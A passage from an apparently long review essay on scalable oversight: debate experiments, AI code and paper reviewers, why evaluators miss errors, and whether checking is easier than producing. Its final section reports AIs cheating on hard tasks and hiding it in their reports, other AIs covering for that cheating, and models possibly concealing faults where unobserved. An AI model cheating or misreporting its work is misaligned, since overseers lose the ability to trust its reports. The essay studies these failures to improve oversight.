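*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debates between language models help judges answer questions about QuALITY passages that only the debaters could read. A tool marked the quotations that really came from the passage. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. These gains are large, but judges without a debate had little to go on except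 the question, so almost any accurate information would have helped them.

Arguments alone have helped less. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a passage write one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. These arguments did not make other readers more accurate, but selected extracts from the passage did. This matches the later finding that quotations help fact-checkers more than verdicts and reasoning.

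*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and other tasks, with weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results were mixed on tasks without that difference in information.

Jain and colleagues also tested a debate display, which showed participants two complete cases with quotations and reasoning, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Participants did no better than unaided people when the assistant's usual verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. The second case seems to have prevented the over-reliance that a single case caused, but it also removed the benefit of a single case. The debate had only one round, so neither side could answer the other, and participants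 could search the web for themselves. A longer exchange might work better, especially if the person cannot easily look up the facts.

### Automated code review

Some developers let an AI reviewer read all of the code and show people only the problems it finds. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding system. They chose to report fewer problems so that more of the reported ones would be real, because engineers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

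$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here *C*<sub>saved</sub> is the harm the comment would prevent, *C*<sub>checking</sub> is the effort of checking the comment, and *C*<sub>false alarm</sub> is the additional harm if the comment is wrong. Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If a bug would take an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth making whenever it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the problem would take only ten minutes, the chance must be above 75%. A typo that would waste two minutes is not worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain.

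By contrast, when OpenAI trains models to write code, it sets the automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less there because no engineer has to read them.

#### What repository access added

Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. When GPT-5 saw only this much, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. A change can look wrong because the reason for it is in another file, or look harmless while it breaks something elsewhere. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

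OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code.

All of these are OpenAI's measurements of its own product, and they show what authors did, not whether the comments were right. Authors often used Codex to make the changes, so some may have accepted a comment without checking it, while others may have dismissed correct comments. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge the comments also had trouble doing so, because they did not maintain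 the code.

#### When the reviewer had less time to think

Trębacz and colleagues then tested how much computing the reviewer needed. They collected problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and limited how much the newer reviewer could reason. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. More computing mostly reduced false alarms. But when they cut the computing, its catch rate fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

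One possible reason is that Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so it may make errors that it is also bad at spotting. Differences between the two sets of code may also explain the result. The test cannot settle this because it contains only problems that somebody had already found, which leaves out any bug, however serious, that the earlier AI reviewer missed.

OpenAI says the reviewer has remained about as effective on Codex's code as on human code. It also says fewer merged changes later need bug fixes, but gives no figures for this. In her talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to release, although she did not think the problem was prominent yet.

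#### Reviewers that find fault with correct code

AI reviewers that cannot run the code may reject a lot of correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy versions of short programs and asked whether each version met a written requirement. On the HumanEval set of Python problems, GPT-4o accepted only 4 of the 164 buggy programs but rejected 43 of the 164 correct ones. When Jin and Chen also asked it to explain each rejection and fix the code, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones.

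The usefulness of such a reviewer depends on the share of programs that are buggy. If one program in ten is buggy, about 29% of GPT-4o's rejections would be correct with the simple question and only 13% with the longer one. A person who sees that most of the warnings are wrong may stop reading them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than GPT-4o, showed a milder form of the same pattern. It rejected 36% of correct HumanEval programs, up from 26%, and accepted 0.6% of buggy ones, down from 2.4%. Across all five models, nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code cited a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement the models had invented.

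When a model reports a bug and proposes a fix, Jin and Chen suggest using the fix to test the report. A program runs the original code and the fixed version on the same tests and compares the results. If the original passes, the report is probably mistaken, although the tests could have missed the bug. This gives the person something to check other than the model's explanation.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

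Criticism from AI models has improved, but different models tend to make the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI models had access to the manuscripts and any code that came with them. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists rated whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and backed by enough evidence.

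| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Of the three, only GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the best human on the combined measure. The comparison may favour the AI models because each could make at most five criticisms, which encourages a reviewer to leave out minor points. Human reviewers had no limit, and one made 72. Judgments of importance are also less reliable than judgments of correctness. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on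 its importance only 60% of the time.

The AI reviewers repeated one another much more than people did. When two different AI reviewers criticised the same paper, 21% of the pairs of their criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of the papers that people had criticised but made only 46% of the criticisms that people had made. A journal that replaced its human reviewers with three AI models would therefore lose many objections, even though the AI reviews would appear to cover the papers thoroughly.

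The AI reviewers also had weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. They often treated normal practice in a field as a flaw. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but a specialist explained that CERN normally keeps such material internal. The AI reviewers also sometimes complained that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

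However, about a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had, and 82% of these were correct. The models read code that people skip for lack of time. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had used a paper's code to check an unclear formula, which he said he did not regularly do himself. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore seems more useful than adding several, as long as someone checks its criticisms. Kim and colleagues did not test whether editors or authors made better decisions after reading the AI reviews.

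### Choosing the help

The best kind of help depends on how often the assistant is right and on the person's task. Suppose showing people the assistant's verdict raises their accuracy by 15 points when the verdict is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong, while showing only quotations raises accuracy by 8 points when the assistant's hidden verdict is right and by 2.5 when it is wrong. The 20-point loss is a guess, and the other three numbers are close to what Jain and colleagues measured.

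| How often the assistant is right | Average change with a verdict | Average change with quotations only |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1.0 points | +5.8 points |
| 76% | +6.6 points | +6.7 points |
| 90% | +11.5 points | +7.5 points |

With these numbers, showing verdicts leads to higher average accuracy than showing only quotations once the assistant is right more than about 76% of the time. A court that wants as many correct decisions as possible could reasonably show verdicts, especially if staff can check each one against a highlighted line. But when the assistant is wrong, people who see its verdict are 22.5 points less accurate than people who see only quotations. If the person's job is to catch the mistakes of a usually reliable model, quotations are the better choice even if the model is right 90% of the time.

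Anyone introducing such a tool should therefore test it on cases it gets wrong, including planted errors, and test it again after reviewers have had some practice. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues suggests that people rely less on wrong advice if they must make an initial decision before seeing it. Deciding first takes extra time, so it may suit high-stakes cases better than routine ones.

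The helper should also be able to find information that the reviewer can't easily get alone, by searching a repository, running a program or locating a passage in a long file. A second model that only reads the same text and gives an opinion is more likely to share the first model's blind spots. Developers can also make the output easier to check, as OpenAI tried by training a model to write solutions that a smaller model could verify. People would then need less help, but they would still need a way to notice when a clear, well-organised answer is wrong.

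## Do the evaluator's limits or the model's abilities decide which errors go unseen?

People tend to explain missed errors in one of two ways. The ability explanation is that evaluators miss errors once the model is more capable than they are, because its remaining mistakes are in work they can't follow. The limits explanation is that evaluators miss errors whenever they lack time, information, skill, useful help or a reason to look hard, which can happen as easily with a weak model as with a strong one.

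If ability decides, oversight works until models reach some level and then fails, and giving reviewers another hour won't save it. If limits decide, oversight is already failing in places, and better working conditions would improve it. The two explanations predict different results from the same experiments:

| What researchers change | Prediction if ability decides | Prediction if limits decide |
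|---|---|---|
| Give people errors from a model much weaker than they are | They catch almost all of them | They still miss many |
| Give the same people, with the same time, errors from a much stronger model | Misses climb steeply once the model passes them | Misses climb only if the new errors take longer to find |
| Keep the output the same but add time, information or a warning | Little changes once the model is ahead | People miss fewer errors |

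### Weak models and planted bugs

Weak models can mislead people. Evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which picked the right option no more often than a coin flip would. Readers with enough time could have caught all of those errors.

In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, contractors missed bugs that other contractors had planted. The two groups had roughly the same skills, but those who planted the bugs knew where they were.

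The education experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors, meaning they gave those errors an agreement score of 2 or lower. If we pick a planted error and a correct rating at random, the experts agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time. Some experts probably doubted other planted errors, but not enough to score them that low. Encouraging them to report weaker doubts would catch more errors but would also raise the false alarm rate above its current 10%.

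Other evaluators seem to have been short of attention. Those in *Plausibility as Failure* relied on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and reported an overwhelming mental load.

Evaluators also do better on the same output when conditions improve, as the limits explanation predicts. Many programmers in the study by Braz and colleagues found a vulnerability in unchanged code only after being warned that one existed. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people with little time did poorly on QuALITY questions by themselves but much better when they could talk to a language model, reaching 86%. That was still below the best human teams without a time limit. Those teams may have differed in more than time, but they did not have superhuman ability.

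So evaluators can miss a model's errors even when the model is no more capable than they are. This doesn't settle whether the same people would miss more errors from a more capable model.

### Keeping the evaluator and changing the model

A good test of this question would give the same people the same amount of time to judge errors from models of very different ability. Few researchers have run a test close to this.

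Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors the same 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the ability explanation predicts, the contractors made nearly twice as many mistakes on the most optimised solutions from the version trained only for correct answers, which had become more capable but whose solutions were unreadable. The version trained to be checkable also became more capable, solving many more problems than the original, but its solutions were as easy to judge as the original's.

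Zhou and colleagues compared 32 models with a wider range of ability, but the larger ones declined fewer questions, so each generation produced a different mix of errors. This makes it hard to tell whether a stronger model's errors are harder to spot than a weaker model's on the same question. Wen and colleagues kept the questions the same, and acceptance of their model's wrong answers and programs rose by 18 to 24 percentage points even though the model's ability hardly changed.

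*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarises an experiment that gave recruiters AI help of higher or lower quality. Experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. The paper's term for this is "falling asleep at the wheel". The better AI seems to have hurt performance by making people try less hard, so the result falls somewhere between an explanation based on the evaluator's limits and one based on the model's abilities.

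#### AI models as the evaluators

The clearest support for the ability explanation comes from experiments in which the evaluator was itself a model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), one model improved pieces of work and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs of results. When the small model Qwen3-8B did the improving, the judge appeared highly accurate, because problems that were hard for Qwen were easy for Gemini. When Gemini 3 Flash did the improving, the judge failed more often, because the problems Flash left unsolved were also hard for the judge. Misjudgments also spiked when Qwen judged its own work.

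The gap between the two models therefore mattered more than how strong the improver was. The ability explanation predicts this, but it needs one correction, since errors escaped even when judge and improver were equally matched. The comparison is also limited because the two Gemini models come from the same developer and may share blind spots unrelated to their ability.

Models from different developers share mistakes too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five performance bands and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Models in the stronger bands made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued in newer models, then as AI improves, a second model becomes less useful to evaluators as an independent check.

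### A better model with the same number of escaped errors

A theoretical model in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests why the effect of ability is so hard to isolate. Lijo asked how long a sensible person should spend checking an AI's draft, using the same search model as before, in which the chance that an error remains unfound shrinks exponentially with time.

Suppose a share *q* of drafts contains an error. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average, fixing it takes *R* minutes, and an error that slips through costs *c* minutes later. One more minute of checking finds an error with a probability of 1/κ times the chance that an unfound error is still there, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when the expected saving falls to one minute, which happens when the chance of a remaining error is

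$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

The formula does not include the model's error rate *q*. As long as *q* is above *q*†, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking a better model's drafts and lets through just as many errors. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The first two rows below apply the formula to a weaker and a stronger model, and the third assumes that the stronger model's errors take twice as long to find.

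| Drafts with an error | Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 3% |
| 2% | 5 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 42% |
| 2% | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 1.7% | 85% |

The reviewer in the second row misses 42% of errors instead of 3%, although the reviewer is just as skilled and the errors are just as easy to find. The reviewer misses more because they sensibly spend less time checking a model that seldom errs. Somebody who looked only at the false positive rate might wrongly conclude that the stronger model's errors had become too hard for the reviewer to find. An experiment on ability therefore has to fix the checking time or at least record it.

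The third row shows how the model's ability could still matter. If a stronger model's remaining errors take longer to find, the reviewer misses more of them even when the reviewer responds sensibly.

The model depends on simplifying assumptions. For example, the rate is not quite constant if the reviewer stops at the first error. Lijo found that such a reviewer lets through 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong and 0.84% when 2% are. A bigger problem is that real reviewers may not know how often the AI errs. In the first row, a reviewer who believed the AI was ten times as reliable as it is would check for about six minutes and let through 8.5% of drafts with an error.

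Lijo tested how false trust affects AI reviewers. The reviewers checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company filings, with the costs stated in their instructions. When told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of its true rate, they checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. Even when they knew the true rate, they did not behave quite as the theory predicts, because they tended to check either everything or nothing.

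The closest evidence Lijo cites about people is a study of consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On a task the researchers chose because the AI handled it badly, consultants with the AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. That looks like misplaced trust, but Lijo points out that people who saw little at stake would also have checked very little, and the published data can't distinguish the two explanations.

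### Unnoticed or undetectable?

Lijo's formula assumes that a reviewer will eventually find any error. If reviewers can't find some errors no matter how long they look, the explanation based on the model's abilities becomes much more worrying. Experiments on evaluators can't show whether such errors exist, because of how researchers count mistakes.

Researchers can record a miss only if they learn of the error from a source more reliable than the evaluator, such as a full test suite, an untimed reader or the person who planted the bug. A published false positive rate therefore includes only errors that could be identified in some other way. It shows that people miss errors in practice, but even a rate of 100% would not show that those errors are impossible to detect.

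When every available check misses an error, researchers record the output as correct and count an evaluator's approval of it as a right answer. Suppose a test suite fails 40 of 100 programs and an evaluator accepts 20 of those, a false positive rate of 50%. If ten of the other 60 programs are also faulty and the evaluator accepts nine of them, the true rate is 29 out of 50, or 58%, but the researchers could not know this.

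Some things are undetectable in a strict sense, but showing this takes a mathematical proof. For example, it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but practically impossible to tell without the key whether encrypted data contains one. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. But a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program, and can send back code that is too tangled to follow and ask for a clearer version.

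Most hard cases fall between errors that an evaluator simply overlooked and errors that no person could detect unaided. Whether an error is detectable depends on who is looking, for how long and with what help. A physician may miss what a specialist in rare blood diseases would see, and a machine-checked proof can settle whether a manuscript's steps are valid when its readers cannot follow them. To test the strongest form of the claim that the model's abilities decide which errors go unseen, researchers would need errors that the best available evaluators miss even with the best available help, and some other way to learn that those errors exist.

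### Is checking easier than producing?

How much to worry about such errors depends partly on an older dispute over whether judging work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging is generally easier. If he is right, people with AI help can supervise work they could not have done themselves, including research on making AI safe.

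One of his examples is NP, a large class of computational problems whose solutions are quick to verify but, most computer scientists believe, sometimes very slow to find. He also notes that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and managers can judge employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

Leike's most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions. That is only 14.5 percentage points more than the 62.5% expected if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers. Agreement also doesn't prove that the decisions were correct. Leike claims only that the experiment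 supports his principle for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the optimistic picture. He writes that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, it would turn out to be bad in ways he had not noticed but would have paid to fix. In a comment, he gives the example of a chair, desk and screen that together hold his neck at a bad angle. His neck hurts much later, and it takes some investigation to find out why. Buyers who don't know what to look for can't reward a better product, so manufacturers have little reason to make one. He expects the same problem when people delegate safety research to AI, because they don't know which properties to check.

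Several commenters replied that this answers a different claim. Checking something can be hard and still be easier than producing it. For example, finding out that a chair is comfortable takes much less work than building one. Wentworth responded that if survival depends on a single feature of an AI system that people can't verify, being able to verify everything else won't help.

The commenters are right about the comparison, but the question of missed errors depends on Wentworth's point that an evaluator can spend a hundredth of the effort that went into producing something and still overlook what matters most. Leike accepts that this happens in some markets, such as nutritional supplements, which he notes often lack the benefits and ingredients sellers claim because buyers don't have the laboratory equipment to verify them. The two mainly disagree about how common such cases are, which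 neither has measured.

Another comment under Wentworth's essay explains why intuition is a poor guide here. NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The fact that checking is easier than solving in NP is therefore little evidence about problems outside it, such as finding the fridge that best serves somebody's long-term interests.

Paul Christiano, whose views Wentworth contrasted with his own, has described how the trouble could build up gradually. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading somebody to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals such as helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so society gets better at the measurable goals faster than at the others. People notice some of the resulting problems and improve their measures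 for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to see what has gone wrong, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has.

A discussion under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* raises an objection to Christiano's account. An organisation succeeds by looking good on a measure only if its success depends on people who watch that measure. A company with false beliefs about its product, the objection goes, will eventually lose to one with true beliefs. How reassuring this is depends on how soon reality corrects the errors, which varies greatly between kinds of work.

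#### Code with a full specification

Leike's principle works best where a complete description exists and a computer can check answers against it. Running the full tests for a programming puzzle takes almost no time compared with solving it. Wentworth's worry hardly applies here, because the description already lists what matters. Optimising the measure is also fairly safe when it covers nearly everything people want.

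Even when an easy check exists, the evaluator needs access to it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students judging programs had a full description of each puzzle but had to come up with their own tests. Leike also makes an exception for code that nobody may run before reviewing it because of what it might do, and suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In OpenAI's study, contractors who had to choose between two solutions without running them did worse as the problems got harder.

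#### Code with a vague specification

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses a website like Instagram as an example of something that takes a team years to write but that anyone can quickly verify is working. Anyone can quickly check whether photos load, but not whether the site leaks private messages, which a visitor would have no reason to suspect.

The planted flaw that let employees buy minus ten vacation days is a smaller case of the same kind. Reviewers could see it in the code only if they thought to ask about negative numbers, and the description was unlikely to prompt that. This supports Wentworth's argument, at least for properties that nobody has written down.

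Leike accepts in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding every bug. His best argument is that they don't have to, because confirming a bug that a model points out is much easier. CriticGPT's higher catch rate supports this. But a reviewer who confirms ten reported bugs still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh, and checking a claim that the code has *no* serious bugs is as hard as checking the code.

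Trębacz and colleagues argue that finding a fault in a code change usually takes a few targeted checks, while writing a correct change may require a broad search. Because one underlying model does both jobs, they expect it to improve at both together, and they watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks. They say there is no clean, direct way to measure whether the reviewer's advantage lasts.

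Christiano's account fits the software company that met its goal of doubling its merged pull requests while reviewers commented on a shrinking share of them. The company can still correct crashes quickly because customers complain within days, but it corrects code that is merely hard to maintain much more slowly.

#### Research claims

Research is the hardest of these cases because its goal is a true and useful conclusion, but reviewers mostly see an argument for one. Some research claims can be checked quickly and reliably, such as a mathematical result with a machine-checked proof, which in this respect is closer to a fully specified program than to an ordinary research paper. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* similarly suggests that some parts of safety research seem easier to evaluate than others.

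For many other claims, the test is what happens in the real world, and that can take decades. One comment under Wentworth's essay lists ideas that looked good until long after people had made them, including zeppelins, supersonic passenger planes and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Expert reviewers could have agreed about all of these and been wrong.

In experiments, human checks on AI-run research have worked unevenly. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), people reviewed an AI system's social science research at fixed points and could stop it there. This sharply reduced critical failures compared with letting the system run freely, and it helped most on an unfamiliar historical data set, where the language model was probably weakest. But many supervised runs still failed on identification, meaning that the data and method could not support the causal claim. A reader who sees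 only the finished paper may miss this kind of fault, since the numbers can be right even when the conclusion doesn't follow.

AI judges don't yet make up for what human evaluators miss. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI judges on the work of AI research agents. The best overall scores were 45.7% for judging reasoning, 54.5% for judging tool use and 47.5% for judging report quality. Several leading models were fairly good at detecting badly formed tool calls but much worse at detecting claims that the evidence did not support. People missed this second kind of error when Wen and colleagues' model invented quotations.

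### From missed errors to missed misalignment

Safety researchers care about missed errors partly because people who regularly overlook wrong answers may also overlook the worse problem of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Evaluators who miss a model's accidental errors will probably also miss errors it makes while pursuing a different goal, partly because they check for both in much the same way. They read what the model wrote, run tests or have another model review it. A programmer who accepts half of all wrong assertions has no obvious advantage when the model's goal is what made the assertion wrong.

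Training on approval also rewards whatever evaluators fail to object to, whether an honest mistake or an unwanted goal. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that on very difficult tasks AIs quite often cheat and don't make this clear in their reports. Other AIs that continue the work often fail to mention the cheating too, partly because the earlier reports have persuaded them. His impression is that AIs are getting better at *seeming* good faster than at being good, especially where the work is hard to check. These observations come from his own experience rather than a controlled measurement, but they concern much stronger models than those in Wen and colleagues' study.

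Good behaviour where people can check it is also limited evidence of good behaviour where they can't. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at Anthropic, makes this argument, though it judges most current models to be pretty well aligned. A model may behave well because it has the right goals or because training rewarded good behaviour, and the two kinds of model could act differently once nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

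#### Why misalignment may be easier to catch than a single error

Evaluators who often miss errors in individual answers can still reliably detect a misaligned goal in a model. A bug in one program may appear only once, but a goal should influence many outputs, which gives people many chances to notice it. Suppose a model's misalignment shows in 1% of its outputs and a careful auditor misses it 70% of the time. Each audited output then has a 0.3% chance of exposing the problem, and an audit of 1,000 outputs has a 95% chance of exposing it at least once.

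Many more audits are needed if the misalignment is hard to recognise. If the auditor misses 99% of cases, 1,000 audits have only a 10% chance of exposing the problem, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. If the auditor cannot recognise the misalignment at all, no number of audits will expose it.

Clean audits have the same weakness. Lijo calculates that somebody who wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong needs 352 audits that find no errors. This assumes that audits catch every error. If they caught only 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, the same 352 clean results would only show that fewer than about 1.9% of drafts are wrong.

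Sampling also works poorly for behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. The chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour in 2% of simulated users scored about the same as before on public safety tests. To catch this, auditors would have needed enough of those users in their sample. Random sampling could do even worse if a model deliberately concealed its faults, because they might appear only where nobody was likely to look.

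A pattern across many cases can reveal a problem that no single case does, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery once enough people used the model. Auditors could look for a similar pattern in the errors in an AI's reports. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the AI's work look worse than it is. If each error were equally likely to make the work look better or worse, an audit that found 20 errors would find 18 or more that made it look better only about twice in 10,000 times.

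Such a pattern would show that something had pushed the errors in one direction, but not what the cause was. A model with the goal of looking successful would produce it, and so would one that had only learned which mistakes raters tend to forgive. In a reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the LessWrong forum, one commenter who otherwise takes the problem seriously agrees that current AIs are very unlikely to be scheming. The cause may matter less for the mundane misalignment that Greenblatt describes, because people who rely on the reports are misled either way.
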